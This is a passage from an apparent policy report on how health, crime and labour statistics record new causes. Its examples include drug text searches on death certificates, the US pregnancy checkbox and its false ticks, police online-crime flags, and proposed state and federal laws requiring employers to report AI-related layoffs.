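On the certificates for 2013, the program found drug names for 72,519 deaths and excluded about 7,500 (10%) of them because of the context. In the Ohio study of robot injuries, reviewers rejected more than half of the keyword hits. Drug names are easier to search for because few have another everyday meaning.

Garnett and colleagues used this method to count 27,542 overdose deaths involving fentanyl or its close chemical relatives in 2017 and 73,297 in 2023. They also found that deaths involving xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers mix into fentanyl, rose from 3,501 in 2021 to 6,096 in 2023. When a new drug appears, the researchers add its names to the list and search all the years again. This gives them a consistent series that includes years before anyone was looking for the drug, which a new code can't provide.

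The count is still a minimum, because a search misses deaths where the certificate doesn't name the drug. The share of overdose certificates that named at least one drug or class of drug also rose, from 88% in 2017 to 96% in 2023, so some of the increase in fentanyl deaths could be due to better reporting, but probably not much. About 8,700 overdose certificates in 2017 named no drug. Even if all those deaths had involved fentanyl, the 2017 total for fentanyl would have been about 36,000, half the 2023 figure.

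#### Deaths with no drug named

The gap used to be larger. Route Fifty's *America's Opioid Epidemic is Way Worse Than We Realized* (2017) reported that a fifth to a quarter of overdose death certificates, depending on the year, named only "unspecified drugs". The economist Christopher Ruhm used certificates that did name a drug to estimate how likely opioids were to be involved, based on the person's characteristics and the kind of county, and applied those probabilities to the rest. This raised the opioid death rate for 2014 from 9 to 11.2 per 100,000 people, or by about 24%.

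*The Effect of Incomplete Death Certificates on Estimates of Unintentional Opioid-Related Overdose Deaths* used a simpler method to estimate opioid deaths from 1999 to 2015. According to its abstract, the method assumed that opioids were as common among a state's unspecified overdoses as among its overdoses in general. The correction added more than 5,000 opioid deaths each in California, Florida and Pennsylvania, the medical news site AJMC reported. The added deaths made up at least 24% of Pennsylvania's corrected total of 20,521.

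The size of the correction depends mostly on who fills in the death certificates. The Hospitalist reported that Rhode Island, Connecticut and New Hampshire named a type of drug for more than 99% of fatal drug poisonings, while Pennsylvania, Indiana and Alabama did so for only about half. Ruhm linked the omissions to states that rely on coroners, who are often not doctors, and to states without central oversight. The official rates made Pennsylvania's opioid problem look much milder than it was.

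Both corrections assume that deaths with no drug named resemble those with a drug named, at least after Ruhm's adjustments. That could be wrong if, say, coroners name heroin when they find a syringe but write "mixed drugs" when they find pill bottles. The official and corrected figures for all opioids grew at similar rates from 2008 to 2014, so the gap between them distorts comparisons between years less than comparisons between states.

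### Emergency codes for vaping injuries and COVID-19

The ICD has a few spare codes for emergencies, and the WHO can assign one within weeks. In the summer of 2019, American doctors began to see young people with severe lung damage who had recently vaped. The CDC started investigating in August, and in September the WHO assigned the code U07.0 to vaping-related disorders.

American hospitals could not use that code until April 1, 2020, long after the outbreak had peaked. In October 2019 the CDC issued guidance on combining existing codes in the meantime, including one for lung inflammation caused by chemicals and fumes. The best-known count for the outbreak, 2,807 hospitalizations or deaths by February 2020, came from state health departments, which checked cases one by one against a CDC definition and did not rely on the new code. The definition required that the patient had vaped in the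 90 days before falling ill and had abnormal lung images, and that doctors had looked for an infection or another likely explanation.

No single test could confirm the diagnosis, so a doctor who didn't ask about vaping could easily have recorded pneumonia. Researchers later found vitamin E acetate, an additive in some cannabis vapes, in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients.

COVID-19 got its code even faster. The WHO created U07.1 at the end of January 2020, about a month after the first reports from Wuhan, and American statisticians adopted it for death certificates in March. They told doctors and coroners to name the disease if it had caused or contributed to the death, and allowed them to write "probable" or "presumed" if they suspected it but had no test result.

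The WHO added a second COVID-19 code for cases without laboratory confirmation. The United States did not use it for deaths, because death certificates don't normally include test results. American deaths under U07.1 therefore include both confirmed and suspected cases, which can't be told apart by the code alone.

The early count of COVID-19 deaths was probably too low, even with a code, instructions and a test. From March to May 2020, about 122,000 more Americans died than expected, while officials attributed about 95,000 deaths to COVID-19. Some of the other 27,000 probably had the disease but were never tested. Others may have died of heart attacks or strokes because they were afraid to go to a hospital. Statisticians could see this gap only because they had a reliable count of all deaths to compare with the COVID-19 count.

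### Why AI is harder to code than a tumor or a drug

Pathologists had examined the tumors, so Davis and colleagues could show that the old codes found only 12% of mesothelioma deaths. Toxicologists can likewise test blood for fentanyl. No comparable test can reliably show whether a chatbot wrote a scam email, or whether scheduling software set the pace at which a worker strained their back. A warehouse cart's software logs might show whether AI was involved, but only if the company shares them.

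Finding AI also explains much less about an injury than finding a disease or drug explains about a death. Mesothelioma is usually fatal, so finding it largely explains the death. Fentanyl is less clear-cut because the person may have taken several drugs, but the amount in the blood helps the coroner decide. When a warehouse cart that uses AI hits a worker, an ordinary cart might have hit the worker too. The definition of AI is also less stable. Mesothelioma was the same disease in 1980 and 1999, but people may stop calling a type of software AI once it becomes ordinary.

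Dual coding would help an agency that added an AI category, but only where the records contain the necessary facts. If a narrative says "hit by cart", coders will put it under vehicles in both the old and new schemes. The new category would then appear from the resulting ratio to have changed little, even if AI had steered half the carts. The code for robotic failures in American injury statistics has the same weakness.

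Ruhm's kind of correction instead requires a group of nearly complete records. States like Rhode Island provided one for drug deaths. No comparable group exists for AI-assisted fraud, but an FBI check of a random sample of complaints could serve the same purpose.

Old records are useful only if someone has kept the text, as with the death certificates that mention xylazine. The FTC purges its old complaints, so a similar search for cloned voices at the end of 2031 would find nothing from 2025.

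The method should work best for named AI products that the person filling in the form can recognize, such as robotaxis or particular medical devices. A police officer who writes "Waymo" gives a coder about as much information as a doctor who writes "mesothelioma".

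## How added flags worked for maternal deaths and online crime

A text search can find a drug only if the doctor wrote its name on the death certificate. American doctors often left out that a woman had been pregnant. If she died of a stroke two weeks after giving birth, her certificate might mention only the stroke, and the coder would count it as an ordinary stroke death. States tried to solve this by adding a checkbox for pregnancy, separate from the cause of death. The checkbox is the closest precedent for an AI tag, because it records a circumstance that may or may not have contributed to the death, and the person filling in the form may not know whether it applies.

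### Why states added a pregnancy checkbox

The World Health Organization defines a maternal death as the death of a woman during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause that the pregnancy brought on or made worse. Accidental and incidental causes don't count. The checkbox records only that the woman had been pregnant (involvement), not that the pregnancy contributed to her death (causal contribution).

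Official figures used to miss many maternal deaths, possibly as many as half, ProPublica reported. *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends* (Rossen, Womack and colleagues, 2020) cites a Maryland study in which 38% of maternal deaths from 1993 to 2000 were not identified as maternal on the death certificate. ICD-10 recommended a pregnancy checkbox, according to Our World in Data, and the United States added one to its standard death certificate in 2003. The checkbox records whether a woman was pregnant when she died, in the 42 days before, or between 43 days and a year before.

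States adopted the new certificate at different times between 2003 and 2017. California wrote its own question, which asked about pregnancy in the past 12 months, and 18 other states already had a pregnancy question of some kind. The national total therefore combined several kinds of certificate, in proportions that changed from year to year. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which produces the official figures, published a rate of 12.7 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births for 2007 and did not publish another national rate until the one for 2018.

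Researchers could still calculate rates from the underlying records, and these more than doubled between 1999 and 2017. Rossen and colleagues, who are federal statisticians, used the staggered adoption to find out why. They compared each state's rate just before and just after it adopted the checkbox, on the assumption that little else had changed at that moment. On average, the checkbox raised the recorded rate by 9.6 deaths per 100,000 births. They then estimated what the national rate would have been if no state had adopted it, and if every state had used it from the start:

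| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1999 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 9.9 | 21.6 |
| Estimated, no state with the checkbox | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| Estimated, every state with the checkbox | 21.2 | 23.5 |

After adjustment for age, race and state, neither estimate changed significantly over the period, so most of the apparent doubling came from the form. But among the states where the form's effect was statistically significant, it ranged from a rise of 38.2 in Louisiana to a fall of 7.8 in Maryland, so a single national comparability ratio would have been badly wrong for both.

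### Ticks for women who had not been pregnant

A higher count is an improvement if the added cases are real, but some clearly weren't. In 2013, certifiers (the doctors, coroners and medical examiners who complete death certificates) marked 147 women aged 85 or older as pregnant at death or in the year before, according to Elsevier's *Good News* (2024), a press release about a later study. These errors would hardly have affected the maternal death rate, because NCHS ignored the checkbox for women aged 55 and over unless the certificate also named a pregnancy-related condition. They are mainly useful for measuring how often certifiers tick the wrong box, because the right answer is obvious without a medical record.

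Such errors were rare everywhere. From 2003 to 2013, North Dakota had the highest rate, where certifiers ticked the box on 0.34% of certificates for girls under 10 and women of 55 or older. In several states the rate rounded to zero. California's rate for the older women was only 0.13%, but 1.14 million of them died there in those years, so certifiers wrongly ticked the box for about 1,500, or roughly 135 a year. By comparison, the whole country recorded 658 maternal deaths in 2018.

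At younger ages a wrong tick does count. Suppose 50,000 women of childbearing age die in a year, 500 of them maternal deaths that certifiers all tick correctly. The table shows what happens if certifiers also tick the box for a small share of the other 49,500:

| Share ticked in error | False cases | Recorded maternal deaths | Share of recorded deaths that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 124 | 624 | 20% |
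| 0.5% | 248 | 748 | 33% |
| 1% | 495 | 995 | 50% |

The figures in the last column are close to what researchers found when they looked for other evidence of pregnancy. *Causes contributing to the excess maternal mortality risk* puts overreporting at 21% in a study of four states and 50% in a study of Texas. Rossen and colleagues' figures for four states imply 32%. An error rate of 1% or less could produce any of these results.

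The errors distort the rate most at older ages, where more women die and fewer give birth. The checkbox raised the recorded rate by 6 deaths per 100,000 births among women aged 30 to 34, and by 145 among those aged 40 and over. More maternal deaths had probably been missed among older women before the checkbox, so some of that increase may reflect real maternal deaths. But in the Texas study, reviewers found no evidence of a pregnancy within 42 days of death for 67% of the women aged 35 and over.

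Wrongly ticking the pregnancy box could also change the main cause-of-death code, whereas an AI tag need not affect the main code. If a certifier ticked the box for a woman with cancer, the coding rules could move her death out of the cancer figures and into a vague maternal category such as "other specified pregnancy-related conditions". This is absorption in reverse, because the new category takes in deaths that belong under the old ones. *Improving US maternal mortality reporting by analyzing literal text on death certificates* examined 1,691 deaths officially counted as maternal in 2016 and 2017 and found that only 36% of the certificates mentioned pregnancy in the written causes. When the researchers recoded the others from the text alone, the most common causes were circulatory disease and cancer, much as for other women of those ages. Some of these deaths were surely maternal, since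 pregnancy can make heart disease worse, but the certificates alone can't show which.

The checkbox also continued to miss real cases. In the four-state figures from Rossen and colleagues, certificates identified 62% of the true cases, and 68% of the cases they identified were true. If the same shares hold for maternal deaths nationally, 100 recorded deaths correspond to about 110 real ones:

true deaths = recorded deaths × share correct ÷ sensitivity = 100 × 0.68 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 110

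The total is only about 9% too low, which might be accurate enough for an international comparison. But 32 of the 100 deaths recorded as maternal were not maternal deaths, and another 42 maternal deaths are missing. A doctor who read the 100 files to learn how to prevent maternal deaths could be misled by the 32 that don't belong there.

### How statisticians repaired the count

NCHS changed its coding rules before it resumed publication in January 2020. Hoyert and Miniño (2020) explain in *Maternal mortality in the United States* that coders now accept a tick as the only evidence of pregnancy for ages 10 to 44, instead of 10 to 54. In those cases, they give a maternal code only to the underlying cause, and the other conditions on the certificate keep their ordinary codes. The new rules created another break in the series between the 2017 rate of 21.6 and the 2018 rate of 17.4.

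An age limit can't correct a pregnancy box ticked by mistake for a woman of 30. Since 2023, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) has asked states to verify ticked boxes by going back to the certifier or comparing the certificate with other records. In 2024 it widened these checks from deaths during pregnancy to deaths within a year of one. About 26% of the records states were able to verify that year had checkbox errors, according to NCHS's *Maternal Mortality Data*. Many of these errors were in the records of women 45 or older, which the 2018 rules would have corrected anyway, but a substantial number were in the records of younger women. NCHS had earlier considered a cheaper method in its *Implementation of New Coding Methods*, a pop-up prompt that asks certifiers to confirm an unlikely entry while they are filling in the form.

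*Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024* (Hoyert, 2026) gives a rate of 17.9 for 2024, based on 649 deaths. Among women aged 40 and over, the rate was 62.3, down from 186.1 in 2017. Much of that fall is probably due to the new rules and checks rather than to safer pregnancies.

### How much of the rise was real

Experts still disagree about whether pregnancy became more dangerous. In *Maternal mortality in the United States* (2024), Joseph, Lisonkova and colleagues counted the same deaths in two ways. By the official method, the rate rose from 9.65 per 100,000 live births in 1999–2002 to 23.6 in 2018–2021. When they counted a death only if the written causes mentioned pregnancy, the rate rose only from 10.2 to 10.4. They concluded that the increase in the official rate came from the way officials counted.

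Part of their evidence is that maternal deaths with cancer on the certificate rose 46-fold, from 0.03 to 1.42 per 100,000 births. This strongly suggests error, since most of these cancers probably had nothing to do with the pregnancy. But the increase accounts for only about a tenth of the total rise.

The CDC objected that the alternative method would miss real maternal deaths. If a pregnant woman dies of hypertension and the doctor writes just "hypertension", only the checkbox identifies the death as maternal. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called it irresponsible to reduce the maternal mortality crisis to an overestimate. K.S. Joseph, the lead author, told ProPublica that the method probably does undercount but is the best available for judging the trend.

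The undercount may have changed over time, which would distort the trend. Rossen and colleagues suggest that certifiers who have a box to tick may be less likely to mention pregnancy in the text. This could explain why recoding the 2015 and 2016 certificates from the text alone gave a rate of 8.7, while their own model put the rate without a checkbox at about 12. If they are right, the rate rose somewhat, even though Joseph and colleagues found it flat. Similarly, supervisors might tick an AI box on an injury form and stop describing the machine, so researchers who later searched the narratives would find less than before.

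Robert Anderson, the CDC's chief of mortality statistics, accepted that the count had gone from too low to too high but was "fairly confident that the increases since 2018 are real". The official rate nearly doubled from 17.4 in 2018 to 32.9 in 2021. Every state had the checkbox by 2018, so its adoption can't explain the jump. The Government Accountability Office linked a quarter of maternal deaths in 2020 and 2021 to COVID-19. More deaths among young women would also have produced more false ticks, but only in proportion to the rise in those deaths.

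Federal statisticians have also criticized the opposite mistake, failing to account for the checkbox. They wrote to the medical journal JAMA that this had biased another study, which had led to alarming headlines, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How the false narrative of skyrocketing maternal mortality gained traction* (2024).

Newer work has narrowed the disagreement only a little. A 2025 study by Robin Y. Park and colleagues attributed 66% of the rise from 2000 to 2019 to the checkbox, HealthDay reported. Earlier estimates that Rossen and colleagues review cover different states and years and vary widely, from 31% to 90%, even though researchers know when each state added the checkbox.

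Case-by-case review gives lower figures. *Pregnancy-Related Deaths in the US, 2018-2022* reports that rates from death certificates are more than 50% higher than those from the CDC's Pregnancy Mortality Surveillance System. In that system, epidemiologists with obstetric expertise read the death records, along with any linked birth records, to determine the cause of death (Busacker, Njie and colleagues, 2026, *Differences Between Urban and Rural Counties in Pregnancy-Related Deaths*). The review takes longer, but unlike the checkbox, it addresses whether the pregnancy caused the death.

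### The online flag in English and Welsh police records

Police statistics have a similar gap because they mostly sort crimes by what the offender did. A man who threatens his former partner through social media may be guilty of the same offense as one who does it by letter, and the offense code alone won't distinguish them.

In the mid-2010s the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, added an online flag to its rules for recording crime. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business, police should flag a record when someone committed the offense, "in full or in part", through a computer, a computer network or another computer-enabled device.

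This design avoids one fault of the pregnancy checkbox, because the offense keeps its code whether or not an officer adds the flag. A wrong flag distorts the count of online crime but not the harassment total. Officers can also often set the flag correctly, since a victim of online threats knows where the threats appeared.

The words "in part" are harder to apply. A smartphone is a computer-enabled device, so a literal reader could flag a drug deal that the buyer arranged by text message, or a burglary in which the thieves found the house with a map app. Two officers could reasonably disagree about both. If police forces interpret the words differently, that alone will make one area seem to have more online crime than another. And as phones become part of nearly every crime, officers who apply the flag literally will end up adding it to nearly every record. A broad definition of AI involvement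 would have the same problem.

In routine inspections, inspectors examine each police force roughly every three to five years and use a sample of incidents to check whether it recorded the crimes it should have, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found*. A force can do well on that measure and still leave off the flag. The regulator's 2024 review, *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, warned that insufficient Home Office oversight was a significant risk to the quality of police figures in general, which had lost their accreditation in 2014.

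The online flag may be accurate despite these weaknesses, but an analyst would need its error rates to tell whether a rise in flagged crimes came from more online crime or from officers applying the flag more conscientiously. A survey of victims could provide only a partial check because it also includes people who never went to the police. Its total would differ from the flagged total even if every flag were right.

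### A cybercrime marker in the international classification

The United Nations uses the same approach in its International Classification of Crime for Statistical Purposes (ICCS), which dates from 2015. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) explains in *Measuring cybercrime through the ICCS lens* (2023) that every crime should fit exactly one category. A separate category for cybercrime would break this rule, because online fraud would fit both cybercrime and fraud. The ICCS instead classifies online fraud as fraud and adds an attribute to mark it as cybercrime. Statisticians can then count all fraud, or only online fraud, without counting any case twice.

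A yes-or-no cyber marker can't show how much a crime depended on a computer. Proposed classifications most often divide cybercrime by the degree of computer involvement, according to the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025). A basic version separates cyber-dependent crimes such as hacking, which are impossible without a computer, from cyber-enabled crimes such as fraud, which can be committed without one. The marker also can't replace an AI tag, because an online scam with a cloned voice and one with a human impersonator would both be recorded as fraud with a cyber marker.

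UNODC was still drafting a statistical framework for measuring cybercrime in 2025, according to a presentation by Rausis (2025), a member of its research staff. Rausis says national figures are hard to compare because countries differ in how many crimes people report or the police detect, how officials register and count them, and how they define and classify them. An agreed marker would help mainly with definition and classification.

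### What made a flag usable

The pregnancy checkbox was precisely defined, with a limit of 42 days, yet certifiers still ticked it for women in their eighties. The guidance and online course that NCHS offers can help certifiers who misunderstand the question. But many certifiers, such as coroners, are not obstetricians and never treated the woman, so even with training they may not know that she was eight weeks pregnant.

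A flag also has no effect if coders don't use it. *Maternal Mortality Underreporting in Brazil Due to Coding Errors (2010–2021)* reports that Brazil's maternal death rate was about 16% higher after researchers reclassified deaths that the pregnancy checkbox had identified but the official coding had missed. They could not check these deaths against source records, so some may not have been maternal.

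Maryland offers the best hint of what validation can do, because it was the only state where the recorded maternal death rate clearly fell after it adopted the standard checkbox. Its old certificate had asked for the date of delivery, and officials were already linking records and reviewing cases. Rossen and colleagues think this may explain the fall, though they can't rule out chance.

Officials can check many pregnancies against birth certificates. Most events involving AI leave no second record that an agency can get as easily, so an AI flag would depend more heavily on whether the person filling in the form knows AI was involved. To interpret the total, readers also have to know what a tick means, which was unclear for the CyberTipline's "Generative AI" box.

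## Proposals for recording AI involvement in administrative data

Most American proposals for recording AI's part in official data concern layoffs. GovAI, an AI policy research organization, counted six bills on AI and jobs in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026. Its paper *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* identifies better data as one of the bills' two main aims, but also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. Several states have gone ahead despite that doubt. Proposals in health care are more technical, because manufacturers usually know that a product contains AI and the difficulty is deciding what else to record about it.

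### What the layoff laws and bills would count

The proposals differ most in how large AI's part has to be before a job loss counts:

| Proposal | Who reports | What counts as AI-related | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 951 (law) | Employers giving notice of a mass layoff, relocation or closure | Caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation | No audit; up to $500 a day for failing to give notice |
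| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 (law) | Employers giving notice of layoffs | Connected to AI or other technological change | Enforcement under the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act (passed, awaiting signature) | Businesses with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones | Due "in full or in part" to AI | No audit; up to $500 a day for failing to report |
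| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal bill) | Publicly traded companies, federal agencies and some private companies | "Substantially due" to AI | None |
| Workforce Transparency Act (federal bill) | AI providers and business customers that volunteer | Any use of a general-purpose AI system | Court orders against deliberate misrepresentation |

California's law adds information about AI to the notices that large employers already send before a mass layoff. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the text that the governor signed on September 30, 2026. Employers must give notice when they close a site with at least 75 people, move it 100 miles or more, or lay off 50 or more employees there within 30 days. If AI or other automation was a substantial cause, the notice must now give the number, occupation and location of the workers being replaced, the tasks the technology will take over,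 and the type of technology. It must also have "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top. The state will publish a summary of these notices and a statewide summary every quarter.

The start date is unclear. Giella gives July 2027, but the signed text contains no date. According to GovBuddy, California laws usually take effect on January 1 of the next year unless they specify another date.

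An employer that sees no substantial AI role leaves this part out of the notice. A notice without it could therefore mean that AI played no part, that it played a small one, or that the employer did not disclose its role. The law adds no new penalty. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) describes the existing fine of up to $500 a day for failing to give notice, but it isn't clear that the fine would apply to an employer that sends the notice on time but omits AI.

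Earlier drafts would also have required employers to give notice when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. At first, the requirement applied if the decision was "directly and primarily due to" AI. A later draft applied it only if AI had caused the decision "in whole", so few employers would have had to give notice. Legislators then dropped the requirement. A California State Assembly analysis had listed hiring freezes among the things policymakers lack reliable data about, and the evidence that AI affects jobs is strongest for slower hiring. All that remains is a one-time report on AI and hiring, due by January 2028. The report has to include only one of four items, so the state could comply by summarizing existing research.

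Connecticut's law, signed in June 2026, requires layoff notices to address whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change, according to Giella. This test is much looser than California's. Giella says the law took effect in October, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that some provisions don't start until January 2027.

#### Annual and quarterly reports

New York's AI Labor Information Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would require covered businesses to report every March on the previous calendar year, whether or not they had a mass layoff. They would estimate how many employees AI had displaced, how many it had led them to hire, and how many had lost or gained hours because of it. They would also estimate how many previously filled positions they had decided to leave empty because of AI. A business that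 failed to report would have 90 days to correct the failure and avoid or reduce the fine. The act does not provide for checking whether the estimates are correct.

The legislature passed the act in June 2026. It was still unsigned on August 27, when its sponsors and several unions urged Governor Hochul to approve it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Giella's December overview of state laws doesn't mention the act, so Hochul had probably not signed it by then. She has until the end of the year to do so (National Law Review, *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System*, 2026). If she signs, the first reports will be due on March 1, 2027, and will cover a year in which most businesses had no reason to track the information they would have to report.

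An earlier bill by the same sponsor, State Senator Michelle Hinchey, included a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI. Hinchey dropped the tax because there was no good answer to where the money would go. The tax would also have made the data less reliable, because it would have given employers a strong reason to report no displacement.

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require companies to report layoffs, hires, unfilled positions and people in retraining every quarter. Companies would have 30 days to send in their figures, and the Department of Labor would publish a summary within 60 days of the quarter's end. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) has the same reporting rules. Neither version provides for audits or penalties.

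The bill would also require the department to publish the data behind its summaries, and it provides for confidential submission only by private companies. A listed company's AI layoffs might therefore appear on a government website. Fear of similar publicity probably keeps New York employers from ticking the box on their layoff notices. However, the department could collect the figures through an existing survey, which would save companies work and might lead them to answer more honestly if their answers were kept confidential.

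#### One layoff, three possible counts

The insurer described earlier lost a large client, bought a claims model and laid off 300 clerks. Suppose its managers believe they would have laid off 200 without the model. Under the New York act, they could truthfully report 300, because AI was part of the reason for the whole layoff, or 100, because only those clerks would otherwise have kept their jobs. Under the California law or the Clarity Act, they could also truthfully report none, if they decide that a third is not "substantial".

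Some bills would require a percentage instead. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* describes a proposal under which, if AI was a "substantial factor" in job losses, employers would estimate in good faith the share it caused. The insurer would write 33%. A percentage is better than a yes or no because readers can see that most of the jobs were lost for another reason, but it depends on managers guessing how many jobs they would have cut without the model.

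The smaller insurer that dismissed only 12 clerks would send no notice in California. It could report those 12 and the seven posts it left empty under the New York act or the Clarity Act. The eight trainees it never hired would probably still be missing, since both measures count unfilled positions only if someone has held them before.

#### Data from the AI companies

The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would collect data on AI use without addressing causes. AI companies and their business customers could choose to give the Department of Labor aggregate figures on what people use AI for, such as writing or coding, by region and age group. The department would publish the figures without naming the companies that supplied them, and agencies could not hold non-participation against a company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft endorsed the bill, as did Erik Brynjolfsson,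 one of the economists behind the Stanford payroll study, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

These figures would help estimate the amount of AI use, the denominator that most counts of AI harm lack. They would not include job losses. The bill also forbids participants to submit data on specific employers, so researchers could not use the figures to check whether the companies that use AI most are hiring fewer people. They could only compare regions, age groups or types of task. Because participation is voluntary, national AI use could appear to fall if a large provider stopped submitting data, and the public database would not show which company had left.

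The bill would also set up a working group on publishing employment data by age and occupation together. This may be the more useful part, because such data would show whether beginners in exposed occupations are finding work.

#### Can employers answer the question?

David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the National Law Review that AI's part in a layoff is ambiguous because most AI tools make workers more productive rather than directly replacing them. Suppose software makes each of 40 claims clerks 25% faster. The insurer then needs only 32 clerks for the same claims, although the software can't do any clerk's whole job. Some managers would blame AI for the eight lost jobs, and others would blame a lack of work. Kertai is right that such answers would be inconsistent. The New York act covers any job lost partly because of AI, but it doesn't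 separate jobs that AI replaces directly from jobs cut because AI made other workers more productive.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas expects the data to be "inaccurate, unhelpful, or both" and warns that lawmakers could draw the wrong conclusions from the totals. He suggests that New York work with AI companies to get data on AI use. Those companies can see that an insurer's clerks use a chatbot to summarize claims, but they usually can't see whether the insurer then replaced the clerks who left.

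The best reply to both critics is to have employers report facts they know, such as which tasks the software took over and how many people used to do them, and let researchers estimate the cause. California's notice includes the tasks, but only when the employer has already decided that AI was a substantial cause. At a Senate hearing that Roll Call covered, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center urged common definitions, and Liya Palagashvili suggested linking businesses' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages. Researchers would then not have to rely on opinions about why a job ended.

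Lawmakers could also test a form before relying on it. A New York bill, S8928, would have employers estimate the percentage of affected positions and would set up a two-year pilot to evaluate the reporting, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The last action listed was the bill's referral to committee in January 2026. The pilot would be more useful if it compared different wordings, since nobody knows how much of New York's count of zero is due to the wording of its current question.

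### What a health record should contain

A report on a medical device can be much more specific than a layoff notice. When a radiologist using an AI program misses a tumor, the most useful facts are probably the product, its version, what it showed the radiologist and what the radiologist did next. If the program rated the scan as low risk and the radiologist agreed, the model may need fixing. If it rated the scan as high risk and the radiologist overruled it, the program may raise so many false alarms that doctors have started to ignore it. A tag recording only that AI was involved would be the same in both cases, and the device codes might be too.

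The software version matters because manufacturers update software while it is in use. If errors start with version 4.2, an investigator who knows only the product's name may also distrust years of sound results from earlier versions. American medical devices already have a unique identifier, which for stand-alone software is supposed to include the version. Hospitals can also change settings, such as the score at which a program raises an alarm, so two hospitals using the same version may get different results.

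Babic and colleagues propose quarterly updates covering changes in how and where devices are used. If an update showed that a third of a glucose device's users were now unlike the patients in its training data, the FDA could ask for a new test before anyone was hurt.

Manufacturers might object that most such changes are harmless and that the FDA would get more reports than it could review. The FDA could limit the number by setting a threshold in advance, such as a certain change in the average age of patients. A harder problem is that manufacturers often don't know which patients their products are used on, because hospitals hold the records and have good privacy reasons not to share them. Hospitals could send only summary figures, but someone would have to pay them to do it. The manufacturer would also still be judging its own product, as it does in many of the FDA's current reports.

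Medical billing in the United States already records some uses of AI. The American Medical Association maintains the codes that doctors use to claim payment. Since 2021 one of them, 92229, has covered eye images that software analyzes on its own to detect disease. The association's guide to AI services classifies them as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, depending on how much of the work the software does.

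A billing code records that a doctor used a service, whether or not anything went wrong. Adverse event reports don't include the total number of eye exams, but a researcher could use the number billed under the code to turn reported failures into a rate. Insurance claims also follow patients over time, so the researcher could compare how often patients examined under the code and patients examined by a doctor later needed treatment for an eye disease. Even a small difference might show up across a hundred thousand patients.

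However, billing codes cover only AI that somebody bills for separately. If a hospital buys a program that decides which scans a radiologist reads first, the insurer may receive only a claim for an ordinary scan. Counts can also change with the payment rules, because doctors will use a code more if insurers start to pay for it. A code for a type of service doesn't identify the product, so two programs, one much worse than the other, could appear under the same code.

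### Five ways to record AI involvement

Agencies can record AI involvement in five main ways, which differ in what they cost and which errors they make:

| | Yes/no box | Graded field | Product and version identifier | Machine reading of narratives | Survey or audited sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Low if reporters don't know or won't say | Low for the same reasons | High for listed products | Limited to what people wrote | Highest, if evidence survives |
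| False positives | Depends on the wording | Fewer in the top grades | Few for involvement | Moderate | Fewest |
| Burden | Seconds | Minutes to hours | Small for reporters, large for the register | None for reporters | Large, but on few people |
| Incentive to hide AI | Strong if answers are public | Strong, especially for the top grade | Weaker | Reporters can leave AI out | Weaker if confidential |
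| Privacy | Little risk | Little risk | Can reveal an employer or hospital | Requires access to full accounts | Sensitive details, few readers |
| As AI becomes ordinary | Loses meaning | Keeps some | Holds up best | Can be repeated with new terms | Questions need updating |

#### A yes/no box

The strongest argument for adding a box is that it would take little time or money. If each of the 2.4 million injury and illness reports from private employers for 2025 had taken one more minute, employers would have spent another 40,000 hours, about what 20 full-time employees work in a year. The agency would also have expenses, but California officials' estimate for an earlier, broader version of SB 951 was small for a state of that size: $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951* (2026).

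A checkbox only works if the person filling in the form knows about the AI and is willing to mention it. Agencies can improve it by defining AI with examples, offering "don't know" as an answer, requiring everyone to answer so that a blank isn't mistaken for a no, and keeping individual answers confidential. California instead made employers announce a "technology displacement" in the first line of a notice that goes to workers and local officials. Workers may well deserve that information, but a notice to inform them and a question to produce an accurate count work best under different rules, so a state that wants both should probably collect the count separately.

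#### A graded field

A graded field has several answers, such as "absent", "present", "contributed", "main cause" and "unknown". If a worker trips over an AI-steered cart parked in its proper place, the AI's involvement would be recorded as "present". It might be recorded as "contributed" if a worker strains their back while working at a pace set by scheduling software, and would be "main cause" if a cart hits a worker its model failed to detect. If the narrative says only "hit by cart", the right answer is "unknown".

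The grades matter because figures with different thresholds are easy to confuse. The National Law Review gives two examples. In a Gallup poll from June 2026, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the primary reason for their layoff. SkillSyncer, a layoff tracker, found that companies cited AI or automation as a contributing cause in 56% of the 267 layoff events it had recorded by July. The figures also differ because one comes from workers and the other from companies, which may want to sound innovative. But even if everyone agreed on the facts, far more layoffs would have AI as a contributing cause than as the main one. With a graded field, analysts could calculate both figures from the same records.

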